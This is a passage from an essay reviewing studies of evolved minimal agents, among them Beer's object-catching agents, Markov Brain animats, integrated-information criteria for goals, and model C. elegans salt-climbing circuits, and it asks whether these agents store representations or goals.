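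The improvement is small, which suggests that blindness at the end of a trial does not always make a task representation-hungry. A robot that is in a suitable place and makes the same move at every step may need no further information. Beer's agent benefits similarly once it has moved too far from a diamond to sense it.

van Dartel (2005), in *Situated representation*, goes further and treats the external memory as a kind of representation. On his definition, a system represents a thing adequately if it can carry out the interaction specific to that thing, or simulate that interaction internally. Beer had explicitly rejected extending representations into the environment. The phrase "external memory" is useful, because it explains how a reactive agent can act on something it no longer senses. But van Dartel's definition seems to include the light-seeker, which interacts with its lamp in a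 highly specific way, and so it puts the light-seeker in the same class as the agent that finds its target in the dark. Anyone who wants to know which agents will still reach the target when contact is lost needs a narrower definition.

### Measuring what the sensors leave out

In *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012) start with nearly the opposite expectation to Beer's. They think that representation-free robotics has stalled and that evolution will produce representations when the task is complex enough. To test this, they needed a measure that increases as an agent represents more.

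They call it R. Let E be the state of the environment, S the state of the sensors and M the state of the rest of the network, including its motors. Write H(E | S) for the uncertainty about the environment, in bits, that remains for someone who can see only the sensors. Then

R = H(E | S) − H(E | S, M).

R is therefore the amount by which this uncertainty falls when one also looks at the rest of the network. R is zero for a camera, whose memory holds only what its sensor chip has just recorded, and for the light-seeker, which has no internal state. Now suppose that a block is equally likely to be moving left or right, and that one internal neuron indicates the direction but the present sensor readings don't. If the neuron is always correct, R is 1 bit. If it is correct nine times out of ten, R is 0.53 bits. Because R can be positive even when the neuron is sometimes wrong, it allows for misrepresentation,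 which many philosophers consider essential to representation.

Marstaller and colleagues changed the catching task so that agents would need memory, and they report that agents do need it. They think Beer's original version can be done without memory. In the new version, small blocks are two columns wide and large ones four, and they drift sideways by one column as they fall. The agent has two sensors on either side of a blind spot, and only three of its eight possible readings identify the size of the block. It can move only one column per step. This speed limit may be part of why it needs memory, because an agent that can't move far in one step has fewer ways of using its position as a record.

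Their agents had two kinds of controller, neither of them a CTRNN. One was the "Markov Brain", a network whose elements are either on or off and change state through logic gates. The name comes from a more general version whose gates can behave randomly, but here they were deterministic. The other was a neural network in which each gate passes a weighted sum of its inputs through an S-shaped function. Both had 16 elements: four sensors, two motors and ten in between. Evolution could rewire both kinds, and each had 200 runs of 10,000 generations.

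Average R rose in both the neural networks and the Markov Brains, but it rose further in the Markov Brains. Eighteen Markov Brains reached a perfect score, while the best neural network made 77 of 80 decisions correctly. At the end of the runs, Markov Brains with higher R tended to score better, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Among the neural networks the correlation was −0.10, indistinguishable from zero. Marstaller and colleagues suspect that S-shaped functions make it harder to store information. Some neural networks evidently became good at the task without their success depending on how much R they had, which weakens the case that R predicts how well an agent does in general.

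Other measurements fit the idea that the Markov Brains came to rely on stored information. As they evolved, their motor activity became less predictable from the sensor readings one step earlier. Their internal states also held more information about where things had been two steps before than about where they were at present. A delay of about two steps is to be expected, because detecting which way a block is moving takes at least that long.

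Marstaller and colleagues reduced one of the perfect Markov Brains to eight logical rules that show how its memory works. Under one rule, element 6 will be on at the next step if element 4 is now off and either sensor 0 or element 6 is on. Sensor 0 can therefore switch element 6 on, and it stays on after the block has passed, until element 4 resets it. Three other elements respond to its state. Element 6 is a stand-in in the strict sense, though only for the fact that something was recently above sensor 0.

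Most of the network is harder to interpret. Marstaller and colleagues found that single elements often carry information about several features of the block, and that the information about one feature is usually spread over several elements. It may even be absent from each element taken alone. For example, if two elements are in the same state for small blocks and in different states for large ones, and each is on half the time for both sizes, neither element alone carries information about size, but the two together determine it exactly. R for the whole network would include this information, but a search through single elements would miss it.

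### Two agents with perfect scores

In *A Tale of Two Animats*, Albantakis (2017) asks whether any of this would show that such an agent has a goal. Her agents, which she calls animats, have Markov Brains with at most two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements. They must catch blocks one column wide and avoid blocks three columns wide. Of 50 evolutionary runs, each lasting 60,000 generations, 13 produced perfect animats. In six of these, the connections form loops. Albantakis compares one of the six with a perfect animat whose connections run only one way, from sensors through hidden elements to motors.

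An observer can say that both animats try to catch small blocks and avoid large ones. This description is accurate, but Albantakis points out that it restates the rule she used for selection. She wants to know whether we also learn something about the animat from it. We can't tell from the score, because the two animats have the same score but very different wiring.

She thinks we can't answer it with R either, because R measures a correlation and doesn't show whether the internal states affect what the animat does. She is right, since a neuron without output connections, like the one added to the light-seeker earlier, could raise R by storing past readings without affecting the animat's behaviour. Training a classifier to decode features of the environment from the network has the same weakness.

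Albantakis adds that the larger Markov Brains studied by Marstaller and colleagues reached an R of only about 0.6 bits, and takes this as a sign that they needed little categorical information beyond their sensor input. That inference is less secure, because the size of a block is a single bit and an agent can't know it before sensing the block. A network that held the size perfectly for the last three fifths of each trial, and registered "not known yet" before that, would also score 0.6 bits if the sensors carried no information about size. So 0.6 bits could be most of the information about size that was available to the agent.

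Her more basic complaint is that someone outside the animat has to choose what E contains. Marstaller and colleagues described the environment by four yes-or-no features: whether any sensor is active, whether the block is to the left or right, whether it is large or small, and which way it is moving. None of these is a goal, and an agent could represent all four without representing that it should catch small blocks. Even a high R, together with proof that the information affects the motors, would therefore show at most that the agent represents the block.

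### Goals and causal integration

Albantakis proposes looking instead at how the parts of the network constrain one another. An element's state carries causal information if it narrows down the network's possible previous or next states. An AND gate, for example, switches on only if both its inputs were on. Two inputs have four possible combinations. If the gate is on, only one of them is possible, which gives 2 bits of information about the past. If it is off, three are possible, which gives about 0.4 bits. The experimenter finds these numbers by setting the network to every possible state rather than by watching it in its usual surroundings, so they reflect causes and not just correlations.

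The criterion comes from integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and others. The theory's measure, Φ (phi), is roughly the amount of causal information lost when one cuts the network in the least damaging way. Φ is above zero only if every part of the network both affects other parts and is affected by them. The two hidden elements in the animat with loops meet this condition, but no set of elements in the one-way animat does, so its Φ is zero. Albantakis concludes that only the animat with loops could have goals of its own, because it contains a small entity with its own boundary. On this view, the one-way animat is a cascade of switches that an observer has chosen to group together.

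She doesn't say that the agent has goals. Its two hidden elements provide at most three causal mechanisms, and she expects goals to require an enormous number. She considers integration necessary for having goals, so one should establish that there is a single system before asking what its goals are.

The main objection is that Φ can differ between networks that do exactly the same thing. One can "unfold" a network with loops into a one-way network by replacing repeated use of the same elements with a longer chain of separate ones. *Consciousness* (2014), a statement of the theory, accepts that a one-way network could reproduce the input and output of a human brain over a limited time, but says this network would have zero Φ and no consciousness.

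He and colleagues compare a recurrent network of four noisy elements with a one-way chain that has exactly the same output probabilities for every input. The recurrent network has 0.28 bits of integrated information and the chain has zero. Recording only the input and the output, at the delay with which the networks respond, could not distinguish them in any number of trials. Recording a single internal element as well would distinguish them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. They also prove that, for any chosen delay, every recurrent network has a one-way network that matches it in this way.

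If having a goal required Φ above zero, two agents could behave identically in every test while only one of them could have a goal, so the goal would explain nothing about the behaviour. Albantakis accepts something like this consequence. She thinks that whether a system has intrinsic goals depends on "what the system *is*, rather than what it *does*". But she argues that integration has a practical advantage. One-way networks usually need more elements to do the same job, so evolution should favour loops when resources are short and the environment is complicated. When she and her colleagues gave animats a harder task, catching blocks of sizes 3 and 6 and avoiding sizes 4 and 5, more integrated networks evolved.

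The argument can't rest on economy alone, however, because the one-way twin is not always larger. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) takes a system of three logic gates with loops between them and relabels its global states so that a one-way arrangement goes through the same sequence. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) explains that such compact versions depend on symmetries in the system's dynamics, and that unfolding otherwise tends to produce a much larger network. Where the symmetries exist, the two systems have the same behaviour and size but different Φ.

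The criterion also gives an odd result for the agent that steers towards a stored position r. The number r affects the motor, but nothing in the agent affects r, so the agent fails the test of integration even though it is the clearest case so far of a system that contains its target. Albantakis could reply that the target belongs to whoever set r, not to the agent. That may be right, but her criterion would then be about whose goal it is. To find out whether and where a network stores a target, researchers will learn more by changing the network's internal states and watching where the agent ends up.

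## Agents that must remember or learn

Beer's circle-catcher senses its object for most of the time it takes to respond. Williams, Beer and Gasser removed that advantage in *An Embodied Dynamical Approach to Relational Categorization* (2008). Their agents watch one object fall, then have to catch a second object if it is smaller than the first and avoid it if it is larger. An agent must therefore catch a medium-sized object after a large one but avoid the same object after a small one, so during the second fall it needs some trace of the first object, which is no longer there.

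Researchers have tested people, pigeons, rats and insects on versions of this task. Williams, Beer and Gasser evolved agents with small CTRNNs to perform it, using the usual method.

### Where the first object's size is kept

The trace could be in the neurons or in the position of the body. Beer says in a talk on this work that both "largely disembodied and strongly embodied strategies" evolve.

A strongly embodied agent could use its position as an external memory, as some reactive agents do. If it moves further left for larger first objects, the angle at which it senses the second object depends on the size of the first. The network can then respond to that angle without storing the size internally. The body stays in place as long as the motors balance, so this memory doesn't fade the way a neuron's state does.

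A researcher who recorded only the neurons of such an agent between the two falls might find no trace of the first object and wrongly conclude that the agent had forgotten it. The researcher could test this by altering the body and the neurons separately during the gap. Moving only the body back to a standard position would ruin the strongly embodied agent's judgement, while resetting only the neurons would ruin the disembodied agent's.

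*Sources of predictive information in dynamical neural networks*, by Candadai and Izquierdo, studies a network of three neurons with no body. The network receives a signal for 5 units of time, then nothing for 10 units, then a second signal that is one step stronger or weaker than the first. It has to output +1 if the second signal is stronger and −1 if it is weaker. All 100 evolutionary runs produced a network that could do this. The best network sorted every pair correctly but scored 93.12 per cent because its output was sometimes slightly off +1 or −1.

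A neuron with a time constant of 1 and no connections would keep less than 0.01 per cent of its state over the ten time units between the signals. But a neuron that excites itself can partly cancel its leak. With a self-weight of 3.6 and a bias of −1.8, small differences around the resting state fade at a tenth of the normal rate, so about 37 per cent of the difference between a weak and a strong first signal remains when the second arrives. Evolution can also lengthen the time constants or spread the trace of the first signal over several neurons.

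### How the paths divide

Beer and Williams analysed the size-comparison agents using both dynamical systems theory and information theory in *Information Processing and Dynamics in Minimally Cognitive Agents* (2015). The dynamical analysis follows the network's state over many trials with objects of different sizes. Early in the second fall, the network has a single attractor and all the paths head towards it. Later, a bifurcation produces two attractors and the paths split into two bundles. The agent catches the object when the network's state heads for one attractor and avoids it when the state heads for the other.

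Paths heading for the same attractor can end up in different places because none of them has reached it when a second attractor appears. The paths are still spread out, in a way that depends on the two sizes, and the new boundary between the basins of attraction falls between them.

A made-up example, much simpler than the evolved agents, shows how this works. It uses the single neuron with a self-weight of 6, a bias of −3 and a time constant of 1. Suppose the first object leaves the neuron in state 4 if it is 2 units wide, and in state 5 if it is 4 units wide. The second object is 1, 3 or 5 units wide, and for the first 5 units of its fall it inhibits the neuron with an input of −0.45, −0.6 or −1 respectively. After that the input is zero.

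With each of the three negative inputs, the neuron has one attractor, at which it is off. At zero input it has two, with the boundary between them at 3. The outcome depends on whether the state has dropped below 3 when the input changes. The table gives the time the state would take to reach 3.

| | Second object 1 wide | 3 wide | 5 wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| First object 2 wide | 6.0 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
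| First object 4 wide | 24 | 7.6 | 2.9 |

In the three cases where the time is longer than 5 units, the state is still above 3, so it climbs to the upper attractor. In the other three, it continues down to the lower one. If the upper attractor means "catch", the neuron reaches "catch" exactly when the second object is smaller than the first, so it compares the two sizes without any part of it doing a subtraction.

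The timing matters as much as the attractors. If the input changed after 8 units instead of 5, the neuron would catch only the smallest object, and only when it followed the larger first object. If the input changed after 2 units, the neuron would catch every object except the largest when it followed the smaller first object. Yet the neuron would still have one attractor and then two on every trial.

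### The quasistatic approximation at work

Beer and Williams use the quasistatic approximation, freezing the sensory input at each moment of the fall, to show one attractor giving way to two. They then plot the actual paths over the changing attractors.

Whether a bifurcation occurs during the fall depends on what we count as the system. If we treat the network, body and falling object as one coupled system, the same equations hold throughout and nothing in them varies from outside, so there is no bifurcation. The paths just start close together and move apart. The bifurcation appears when we treat the network alone as the system and its input as a parameter. It is no less real for that, since it correctly describes what the network would do if the input stopped changing. But the attractors change as the agent moves, because its movement changes the input that determines them.

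The approximation is useful here partly because the network lags behind its input. If the network settled fully at each moment, all the paths would reach the single attractor early in the second fall, and the differences between them would become too small to use. A disembodied agent would then lose the size of the first object before it could compare the two objects. During that part of the fall, it retains the size only because its network has not finished settling.

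### Following the size among the neurons

The second analysis starts from mutual information, which measures how much one learns about one quantity from another. If C is the size of the first object and N the state of a neuron at some moment, then

I(C; N) = H(C) − H(C | N).

H is again uncertainty in bits, before and after observing the neuron's state. With eight equally likely sizes, H(C) is 3 bits. A neuron whose state reveals only whether the size is in the upper or lower half carries 1 bit of information about size.

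During the gap the sensors are empty, so they carry no information about the first object. R, the measure that Marstaller and colleagues use, then reduces to the mutual information between that object and the rest of the network. This makes the gap a good time to test whether the network has stored the object's size, because the experimenter doesn't have to subtract any information from the sensors.

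Beer and Williams calculate the mutual information for each neuron at each moment. During the first fall, this shows how information about the first object's size spreads through the network and which neurons still hold it at the end. During the second fall, they measure how much information each neuron carries about the *relative* size of the two objects, which the agent must act on. One neuron carries the most information about relative size while the paths for catching and avoiding are furthest apart.

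The made-up neuron uses the first object's size to decide whether to catch, and loses most of that information in the process. If all six pairs of sizes are equally likely, the neuron's state just before the second object appears carries 1 bit about the first object's size, which is enough to identify it, but only 0.08 bits about whether to catch. Once the neuron has settled, its state carries 1 bit about whether to catch, which fully determines the decision, but only 0.08 bits about the first object's size.

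In the same example, an agent could score well without any memory. If it always caught the smallest second object and always avoided the largest, it would be right on four of the six pairs, and guessing on the other two would bring its average to five out of six. Candadai and Izquierdo's design avoids most of this problem by making the second signal only one step stronger or weaker than the first, so the second signal's strength alone reveals little about which was stronger, except at the ends of the range.

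### Information that random networks also carry

A high information reading does not by itself show that a network can do the task. Candadai and Izquierdo gave the same signals to 100 random networks, which could not do the task. While the first signal was on, these networks carried as much information about the second signal as the evolved networks did.

The second signal is always one step from the first, so any network affected by the first also carries information about what comes next. Candadai and Izquierdo call this predictive information, although the random networks are not predicting anything in the ordinary sense. A probe trained on one of them might forecast the second signal quite well, and a researcher could easily mistake a regularity in the experiment for an expectation in the network.

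When Candadai and Izquierdo allowed nine possible second signals for each first signal instead of two, the information dropped. If the possibilities are equally likely, knowing the first signal leaves 3.2 bits of uncertainty about the second instead of 1. The evolved networks still did the task as well as before, without further training.

What distinguishes the evolved networks is that they keep the information. At the start of the gap both kinds have about the same amount, but by the end the random networks have lost much of theirs. Averaging over the whole task hides this difference. (Strictly, two different states of a noise-free CTRNN never merge completely, so how much a network has "lost" depends on how finely one measures its state. Candadai and Izquierdo report that the way their evolved networks take up this information also survives noise.)

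Partial information decomposition shows where the information comes from. It separates what only one source supplies, what two sources both supply, and what emerges only when the two are combined. At first, only the environment supplies information about the first signal. As the network responds, the environment and the network come to supply the same information. Between the two signals, the network is the only source. When the second signal arrives, the information from the two sources overlaps again, because each signal carries information about the other.

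Candadai and Izquierdo tested the method on two kinds of network where the direction of influence was known. 100 evolved networks generated a rhythm that drove their environment, while 100 random networks passively received recordings of that rhythm. Both kinds carried similar amounts of information about what the environment would do next. The decomposition distinguished them only near the start of each run, before network and environment had synchronised. The method also assumes that influence runs only one way between network and environment. Beer and Williams's agents affect their own input when they move, a harder case that Candadai and Izquierdo leave to future work. They also accept that a firm causal conclusion requires changing one variable at a time.

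### Two explanations of one decision

Mutual information is calculated across trials with different object sizes, so it has no value for a single trial, and it depends on which sizes the experimenter chose and how often each occurred. It can locate the trace of the first object in particular neurons, which a plot of paths can do only if someone labels the paths by size. But it can't explain why the network goes on to catch rather than avoid.

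The dynamical account can follow a single trial, and it explains the division by where the state is when the second attractor appears. It also predicts that a push across the boundary just after the bifurcation should reverse the decision, while the same push much later, when the bundles are far apart, should have no lasting effect. Information measured on undisturbed trials does not support this kind of prediction.

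Using both accounts also helps avoid mistakes that could come from using only one. The information shows that the network still distinguishes between trials early in the second fall, when the single attractor might suggest otherwise. The dynamics suggest that the neuron with the information peak may just be where the separation of the paths shows up most clearly, although the peak alone might make it look like a "smaller than" detector that makes the decision.

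### Learning which smell means food

An agent in the size-comparison task needs its memory for only one trial. *The Dynamics of Associative Learning in Evolved Model Circuits* (Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer, 2007) studies agents that must remember something from one trial to the next. An agent receives one of two smells, followed by food, and must open its mouth if the food is edible and keep it closed if not. The first smell precedes edible food in one environment, and the second smell does in the other. The experimenters switch between the environments without warning, and the agent can tell which one it is in only from a positive or negative reinforcement signal.

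Even a perfect agent must make mistakes, because the first meal after a switch is the first sign that anything has changed. It can then change its response.

The connection weights stay fixed throughout an agent's life, so whatever the agent learns must be stored in the network's state. In *Levels of Dynamics and Adaptive Behavior in Evolutionary Neural Controllers*, Blynel and Floreano compared CTRNNs with networks whose connections do change during life, on two tasks that involved something like reinforcement learning and adapting to unpredictable changes. The two kinds performed about equally on both tasks, although the networks with changeable connections did better in some conditions. At least for tasks this simple, an agent can learn through lasting changes in its network's state instead of changes in its connections.

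Phattanasri and colleagues evolved circuits of up to six neurons and focused on the simplest successful ones, which had three. Such a circuit has to keep a trace of the smell until the food comes, and keep the current rule for much longer.

The negative signal is the same input whichever rule the agent is following, but it has to switch the network from either rule to the other. A single neuron couldn't exchange two states during such a signal, because its state moves along a line and two states that receive the same input can never pass each other. With three neurons, the state space has three dimensions, so paths can go round one another.

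### From clusters of states to a machine

To find out how the circuits do this, Phattanasri and colleagues also began with the quasistatic approximation, drawing phase portraits for fixed inputs such as a constant smell. They then followed the circuits' state through normal trials, as smells and reinforcement signals came and went.

The exact path of the network's state differs from trial to trial, so they sampled the state at the end of every smell and every reinforcement signal. The samples fell into separate clusters. They treated each cluster as a single state and drew an arrow for each event that takes the network from one cluster to another. The result was a finite-state machine, which has a limited number of states and a fixed rule for which state follows which.

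The machine has two cycles, one for each rule. As long as the agent's responses turn out well, the machine repeats the same cycle of smell, response and reinforcement. Negative reinforcement after an environmental switch moves the machine into the other cycle, where the same two smells have the opposite effect on the agent's mouth. The network's location in its state space therefore reflects which environment the agent has recently been in.

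The network passes through the clusters at the important moments in this cycle, but it need not reach an attractor at any point. Settling first could even be a disadvantage, because a settled network may respond more slowly to the next event.

Phattanasri and colleagues say that extracted machines "merely summarize the normal operation" of the circuits, but also that the circuits work by implementing them. Both descriptions can be right. The phase portraits can be used to predict the response to a smell that lasts twice as long as usual, but an extracted machine can't, because it leaves out where in a cluster the state lies and how long each step takes. Within normal trials, though, the choice of clusters can be tested by checking whether all the states in one cluster go to the same next cluster after the same event. A poor choice would fail this test. If the clusters pass, the division reflects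 something about the circuit, which counts against van Gelder's view that smooth dynamics can only be divided into steps arbitrarily.

The machine is also the best evidence so far that dynamical analysis can uncover something like stored information in a network that nobody designed. Bullock doubted this was possible. Nobody told the analysts which neuron to look at. They found two cycles because the circuit had to behave differently after identical smells.

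### A stored size and a stored rule

Beer asks when an internal state represents something, and a disembodied size-comparison agent seems to be one of the easier cases. After the first object has gone, the network keeps a trace of its size, and the agent's response to the second object depends on that trace. The trace stands in for something absent, as both Mirolli's criterion and the stricter definition of representation require. The rule in the smell task is less like an object, but it is also a fact about the world that the agent can't sense when it acts. Beer's agents therefore don't show that evolved networks in general do without representations, because although some do, others have a task that makes a stored trace hard to avoid.

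A *goal* is harder to find among the things these agents store. The agent compares the second object with the stored size of the first to choose between catching and avoiding it. The stored size is not a setpoint like a thermostat's, because a thermostat acts to bring the temperature to its setpoint, whereas nothing the agent does brings the second object's size closer to the first's. If someone increased the stored size during the gap, the agent should catch some objects that it would otherwise have avoided, but it would still catch an object by moving underneath it. When larger and smaller second objects are equally likely after every first object, the stored size carries no information about which response will be right.

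The stored rule comes closer to being an internal goal. Someone who pushed the network from one cycle into the other would make the agent open its mouth for the opposite smell, and could fairly say that they had changed what it was seeking. But the change wouldn't last, because the agent would soon eat something inedible, receive a negative signal and switch back. The agent ends up eating edible food in both environments, but the rule doesn't contain that outcome, because it reverses from one environment to the other.

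The circuit's response to reinforcement seems to be the part that stays constant. If an experimenter swapped the positive and negative signals, the extracted machine implies that the agent would keep any rule that led it to inedible food and abandon any rule that led it to edible food. As with the sign of k in the light-seeker, the experimenter can reverse what the agent ends up pursuing by changing a connection, without altering anything the agent has stored.

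## Climbing a chemical gradient and switching between two foods

The agents in the smell task wait for food to come to them. Agents that have to travel to their food look more as if they are pursuing a goal. One is a simulated worm that steers to where salt is most concentrated. Another needs two different foods and keeps travelling between them, so its destination changes during its life.

### A worm that sweeps its head

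The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped nearly all the connections between them. It eats bacteria that release salt and can find them by climbing a salt gradient. One method is klinotaxis, in which the worm gradually bends its path towards the higher concentration.

Eduardo Izquierdo and Shawn Lockery modelled klinotaxis in 2010 with salt sensors that connect directly to motor neurons. Izquierdo and Beer (2013), in *Connecting a Connectome to Behavior*, added the neurons in between. They searched the worm's wiring diagram for paths from ASE, the pair of cells that does most of the salt sensing, to SMB, four neurons in the neck that control how widely the worm swings from side to side. Almost 90 per cent of the worm's neurons lie on such a path. They kept only the shortest paths and the better-connected pairs of neurons, which left two pairs of interneurons,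 AIY and AIZ. The model therefore has ten neurons, and the signal passes from ASE to AIY to AIZ to SMB. Experiments had already implicated AIY and AIZ in klinotaxis, but Izquierdo and Beer did not use this in their search.

The wiring diagram doesn't show how strong the connections are or whether they excite or inhibit, so a genetic algorithm had to find these values. It placed each worm 4.5 centimetres from the peak of a gradient, facing a random direction, and calculated

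score = 1 − (average distance from the peak)/(starting distance)

over 500 seconds. It also spun the worm to a new random heading about every 30 seconds. The worm moves at 0.022 centimetres per second, so even one that went straight to the peak and stayed there would score only about 0.80.

Of 100 runs, 17 produced worms that scored below 0.5, and 27 produced worms that scored at least 0.75. Izquierdo and Beer analysed these 27. In longer trials, which raise the highest possible score, these worms averaged 0.87 and always reached the peak. They did equally well in a bell-shaped gradient, although they had evolved in cone-shaped ones.

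### How a change in salt becomes a turn

The two ASE cells respond to changes in concentration. The left cell, ASEL, responds to rises and the right cell, ASER, to falls. In the model, both depend on the quantity

d = (average concentration over the last N seconds) − (average over the M seconds before that).

ASEL's activity equals d when d is positive, and ASER's equals −d when d is negative. Otherwise, each cell is silent. If the concentration rises steadily at a rate g, d is g(N + M)/2, whatever the concentration. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Neural model generating klinotaxis behavior accompanied by a random walk*, gave ASEL an all-or-none response instead, and their evolved networks still produced klinotaxis.

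The worm crawls by swinging its head from side to side, with one full cycle every 4.2 seconds. Suppose the salt lies to its left. When the head points furthest left, the concentration rises, and the circuit weakens the next turn, which is to the right. When the head points furthest right, the concentration falls, and the circuit strengthens the next turn, which is to the left. Both changes turn the worm's path left, towards the salt.

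A simplified calculation shows that this works from any heading. Let β be the angle between the worm's direction of travel and the steepest way up, positive if the worm is pointing too far to the left. The head swings through an angle a on each side, v is the worm's speed, G is the steepness of the gradient, and κ is how strongly a change in concentration affects the next turn. At the left and right ends of the swing, the concentration at the head changes at the rates vG cos(β + a) and vG cos(β − a). A rise on the left rotates the path to the left and a rise on the right rotates it to the right, so the net leftward rotation per cycle is

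κvG[cos(β + a) − cos(β − a)] = −2κvG sin a · sin β.

If the worm points too far left, it rotates right, and vice versa. It doesn't rotate when it points straight up or straight down the gradient, but small deviations from straight up shrink, while small deviations from straight down grow. A worm that rotates by 10 degrees per cycle when moving straight across the gradient will take 14 cycles, or about a minute, to turn from that heading to within 10 degrees of the steepest way up.

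Like the light-seeker, the model worm compares two readings, but it takes them at different times instead of with two sensors. It can't stop where the salt concentration peaks, because its speed is constant. When it overshoots, the concentration falls and the worm turns back.

The calculation predicts that the rotation varies as the sine of β, and in proportion to G sin β, the part of the gradient that runs across the worm's path. Izquierdo and Beer found both relationships in their evolved worms, and biologists had found similar ones in real worms. The match is good evidence for the model because the evolved worms were scored only on closeness to the peak, not on how they steered. They also turned more sharply when heading away from the peak than when heading towards it. My calculation leaves out this difference because it treats κ as constant, and nobody had yet looked for it in real worms.

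### Where the direction of the turn comes from

The circuit has to weaken right turns at one moment and left turns at another, yet the motor neurons on both sides of the neck receive the same salt signal. They also receive the rhythm that swings the head, which excites one side while it inhibits the other. The salt signal affects each side differently because a neuron already near its maximum output barely responds to further input.

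Suppose the inputs to the two sides are 4 and 0 at one end of the rhythm. The logistic function σ converts these to outputs of 0.98 and 0.50, and the worm turns at a rate proportional to the difference, 0.48. If a rise in salt adds 1 to both inputs, the outputs become 0.99 and 0.73, and the difference shrinks to 0.26. If a fall in salt subtracts 1 from both, the difference grows to 0.68. Half a cycle later the two sides have swapped inputs, so the same signal weakens or strengthens a turn in the opposite direction. The salt signal therefore controls only how sharply the worm turns, and the phase of the head swing determines the direction.

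An investigator could send the worm somewhere else by moving the salt, but the worm has no stored location or concentration to change. Adding the same amount of salt everywhere leaves d unchanged, so the network never receives the concentration itself and can't compare it with a target.

Reversing the sign of the connections from AIY to AIZ should send the worm down the gradient, provided that AIZ stays within its sensitive range. The signal crosses three connections between ASE and SMB, which allows eight combinations of signs. Izquierdo and Beer point out that only half of these suit a given set of motor neurons. Delaying the salt signal's arrival at the neck by half a cycle should also send the worm away from the salt, because the signal would then weaken the wrong turn, even though every connection kept its sign and strength.

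### Where the salt signal can be read

Izquierdo, Williams and Beer (2015), in *Information Flow through a Model of the C. elegans Klinotaxis Circuit*, measured how much information each part of the same circuits carries about a change in salt. They disconnected the model worm from its surroundings, presented 2,200 changes of different sizes, and calculated the mutual information between the size of the change and each neuron's response.

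In the best circuit, one AIY cell carries information about both rises and falls in concentration, and the other only about the largest rises. The two AIZ cells carry similar amounts of information because a gap junction, which connects them electrically, passes the signal from one to the other. When the concentration changes at a constant rate, the AIY pair retains about 80 per cent of the information in ASE and the AIZ pair about 76 per cent. The neck retains about 48 per cent on average, but almost none at the middle of each swing, when the two sides cancel.

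Each SMB neuron acts as a gate that lets the salt signal through during part of the head swing and blocks it during the rest, as we would expect from the example with inputs of 4 and 0. Someone who sampled one of these neurons only while it was blocking the signal would wrongly conclude that it had nothing to do with salt.

Connection strengths vary widely among the successful circuits, but the pattern of information is much the same. Almost all the circuits have one informative AIY cell, two similar AIZ cells and gating in SMB. Izquierdo and colleagues conclude that information flow can reveal principles that are not apparent from the individual parameters. The parameters can also be misleading, since in the best circuit the AIY gap junction is stronger than the AIZ one but transfers less information.

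However, a cell that carries little information can still matter to performance. In the 2013 study, usually only one of the two AIY cells carried much information, but removing either one severely reduced performance in most of the networks. This may be because removing a cell also removes its steady output, which may help keep the next cell in its sensitive range.

All these measurements concern *changes* in salt concentration. While a worm crawls freely, a probe might also decode the direction of the peak, because the concentration rises when the head swings towards it. But the probe would be decoding the steering signal, not a record of the destination. After a single step in concentration, that signal fades within one cycle of the head's swing.

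### A remembered salt concentration

Real worms prefer the salt concentration at which they previously grew with food, so they move up the gradient if the present concentration is lower and down it if it is higher. Hironaka and Sumi adapted the ten-neuron circuit to explain this in *A neural network model that generates salt concentration memory-dependent chemotaxis*.

Their explanation centres on the connection from ASER to AIY. ASER steadily releases the neurotransmitter glutamate, releasing more when the present concentration is below the remembered one and less when it is above. AIY has excitatory and inhibitory glutamate receptors that differ in sensitivity, so Hironaka and Sumi suggest that a change in the steady release can switch the connection between excitatory and inhibitory. They evolved circuits for climbing the gradient, with AIY inhibiting AIZ as experiments had shown, and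 the best one scored 0.877. In this circuit ASER inhibits AIY. When they changed only that connection, making it excitatory, the worm preferred lower concentrations.

The sign of the connection from ASER to AIY does not encode the worm's goal, because its effect depends on the rest of the circuit. When Hironaka and Sumi evolved circuits without fixing the sign of the connection from AIY to AIZ, the best one had an excitatory connection from ASER to AIY and still climbed, with a score of 0.855. In the other circuit, the worm descends when this connection is excitatory. Recordings from real worms favour the circuit with the inhibitory connection, because AIZ becomes more active when ASER does.

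The remembered concentration does work like a setpoint. A worm that climbs the gradient when the concentration is below c* and descends when it is above c* will end up near places where the concentration is c*, and changing c* should move it to different places. This seems to satisfy the strict definition of a goal representation, although the worm stores a concentration and not a location. However, the modelled circuit contains neither the memory nor whatever compares it with the present concentration. Reviewers of Hironaka and Sumi's paper object that the connection is set by hand, as inhibitory in one model and excitatory in another, so neither model can switch by itself.

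### An agent that needs two foods

In *Action Switching in Brain-Body-Environment Systems*, Agmon (2014) describes an agent that does switch by itself, which came from a project with Beer. It lives on a square plane, 100 units on each side, with two patches of food that give off different chemicals. The smell of each patch weakens with the square of the distance from it.

Two stalks extend 6 units from the agent's body, and each carries one sensor per chemical. Two motors push the body, one on each side. The difference between their forces turns the agent, and the sum drives it forward. The body contains two nutrient stores, one for each food, with levels between 0 and 10. Each level falls by 0.004 at every time step and rises by 0.02 per step while the agent is on the matching food. The agent dies when either store is empty.

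The controller is a CTRNN with 14 neurons: four for smell, two that sense the nutrient levels, six interneurons and two motor neurons. Its score is how long the agent survives, up to 5,000 steps, averaged over 11 environments, with no direct reward for approaching food or for switching. A full store lasts 2,500 steps, and the agent has to spend at least a fifth of its time on each food to balance its losses.

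The best agent from 20 evolutionary runs survived for 86 per cent of the maximum time, so it must have starved early in at least one environment. It typically goes to one food, loops over it for a while, then leaves for the other and does the same.

Agmon tested what controls this by holding the nutrient levels fixed. With store 1 at 0.5 and store 2 at 10, the agent went to food 1 and stayed there for the whole run. With the levels reversed, it went to food 2 and stayed there. With both stores full, it wandered without approaching either food. With both nearly empty, it moved in tight circles and drifted slowly away from its starting point.

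If the agent chose its actions in order to keep both stores above zero, it should head for food most urgently when both are low, but it moves in tight circles instead. Agmon notes that these levels don't occur together in normal runs, so selection didn't act against the behaviour. An observer's description of the agent as having this goal therefore fits only in conditions like those in which it evolved.

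### What keeps the agent at one food and what makes it leave

Agmon fixed the stores as in the test for food 1, set the smell of food 2 to zero, and calculated where the network would settle for each pair of readings from the two stalks. The network has one stable resting state for each pair, and that state shifts as the readings change. When the smell is stronger on one side, the motors turn the agent to that side, and when the readings are about equal, they drive it forward. The agent thus finds the food much as the light-seeker finds its lamp, and the nutrient levels determine which smell it follows.

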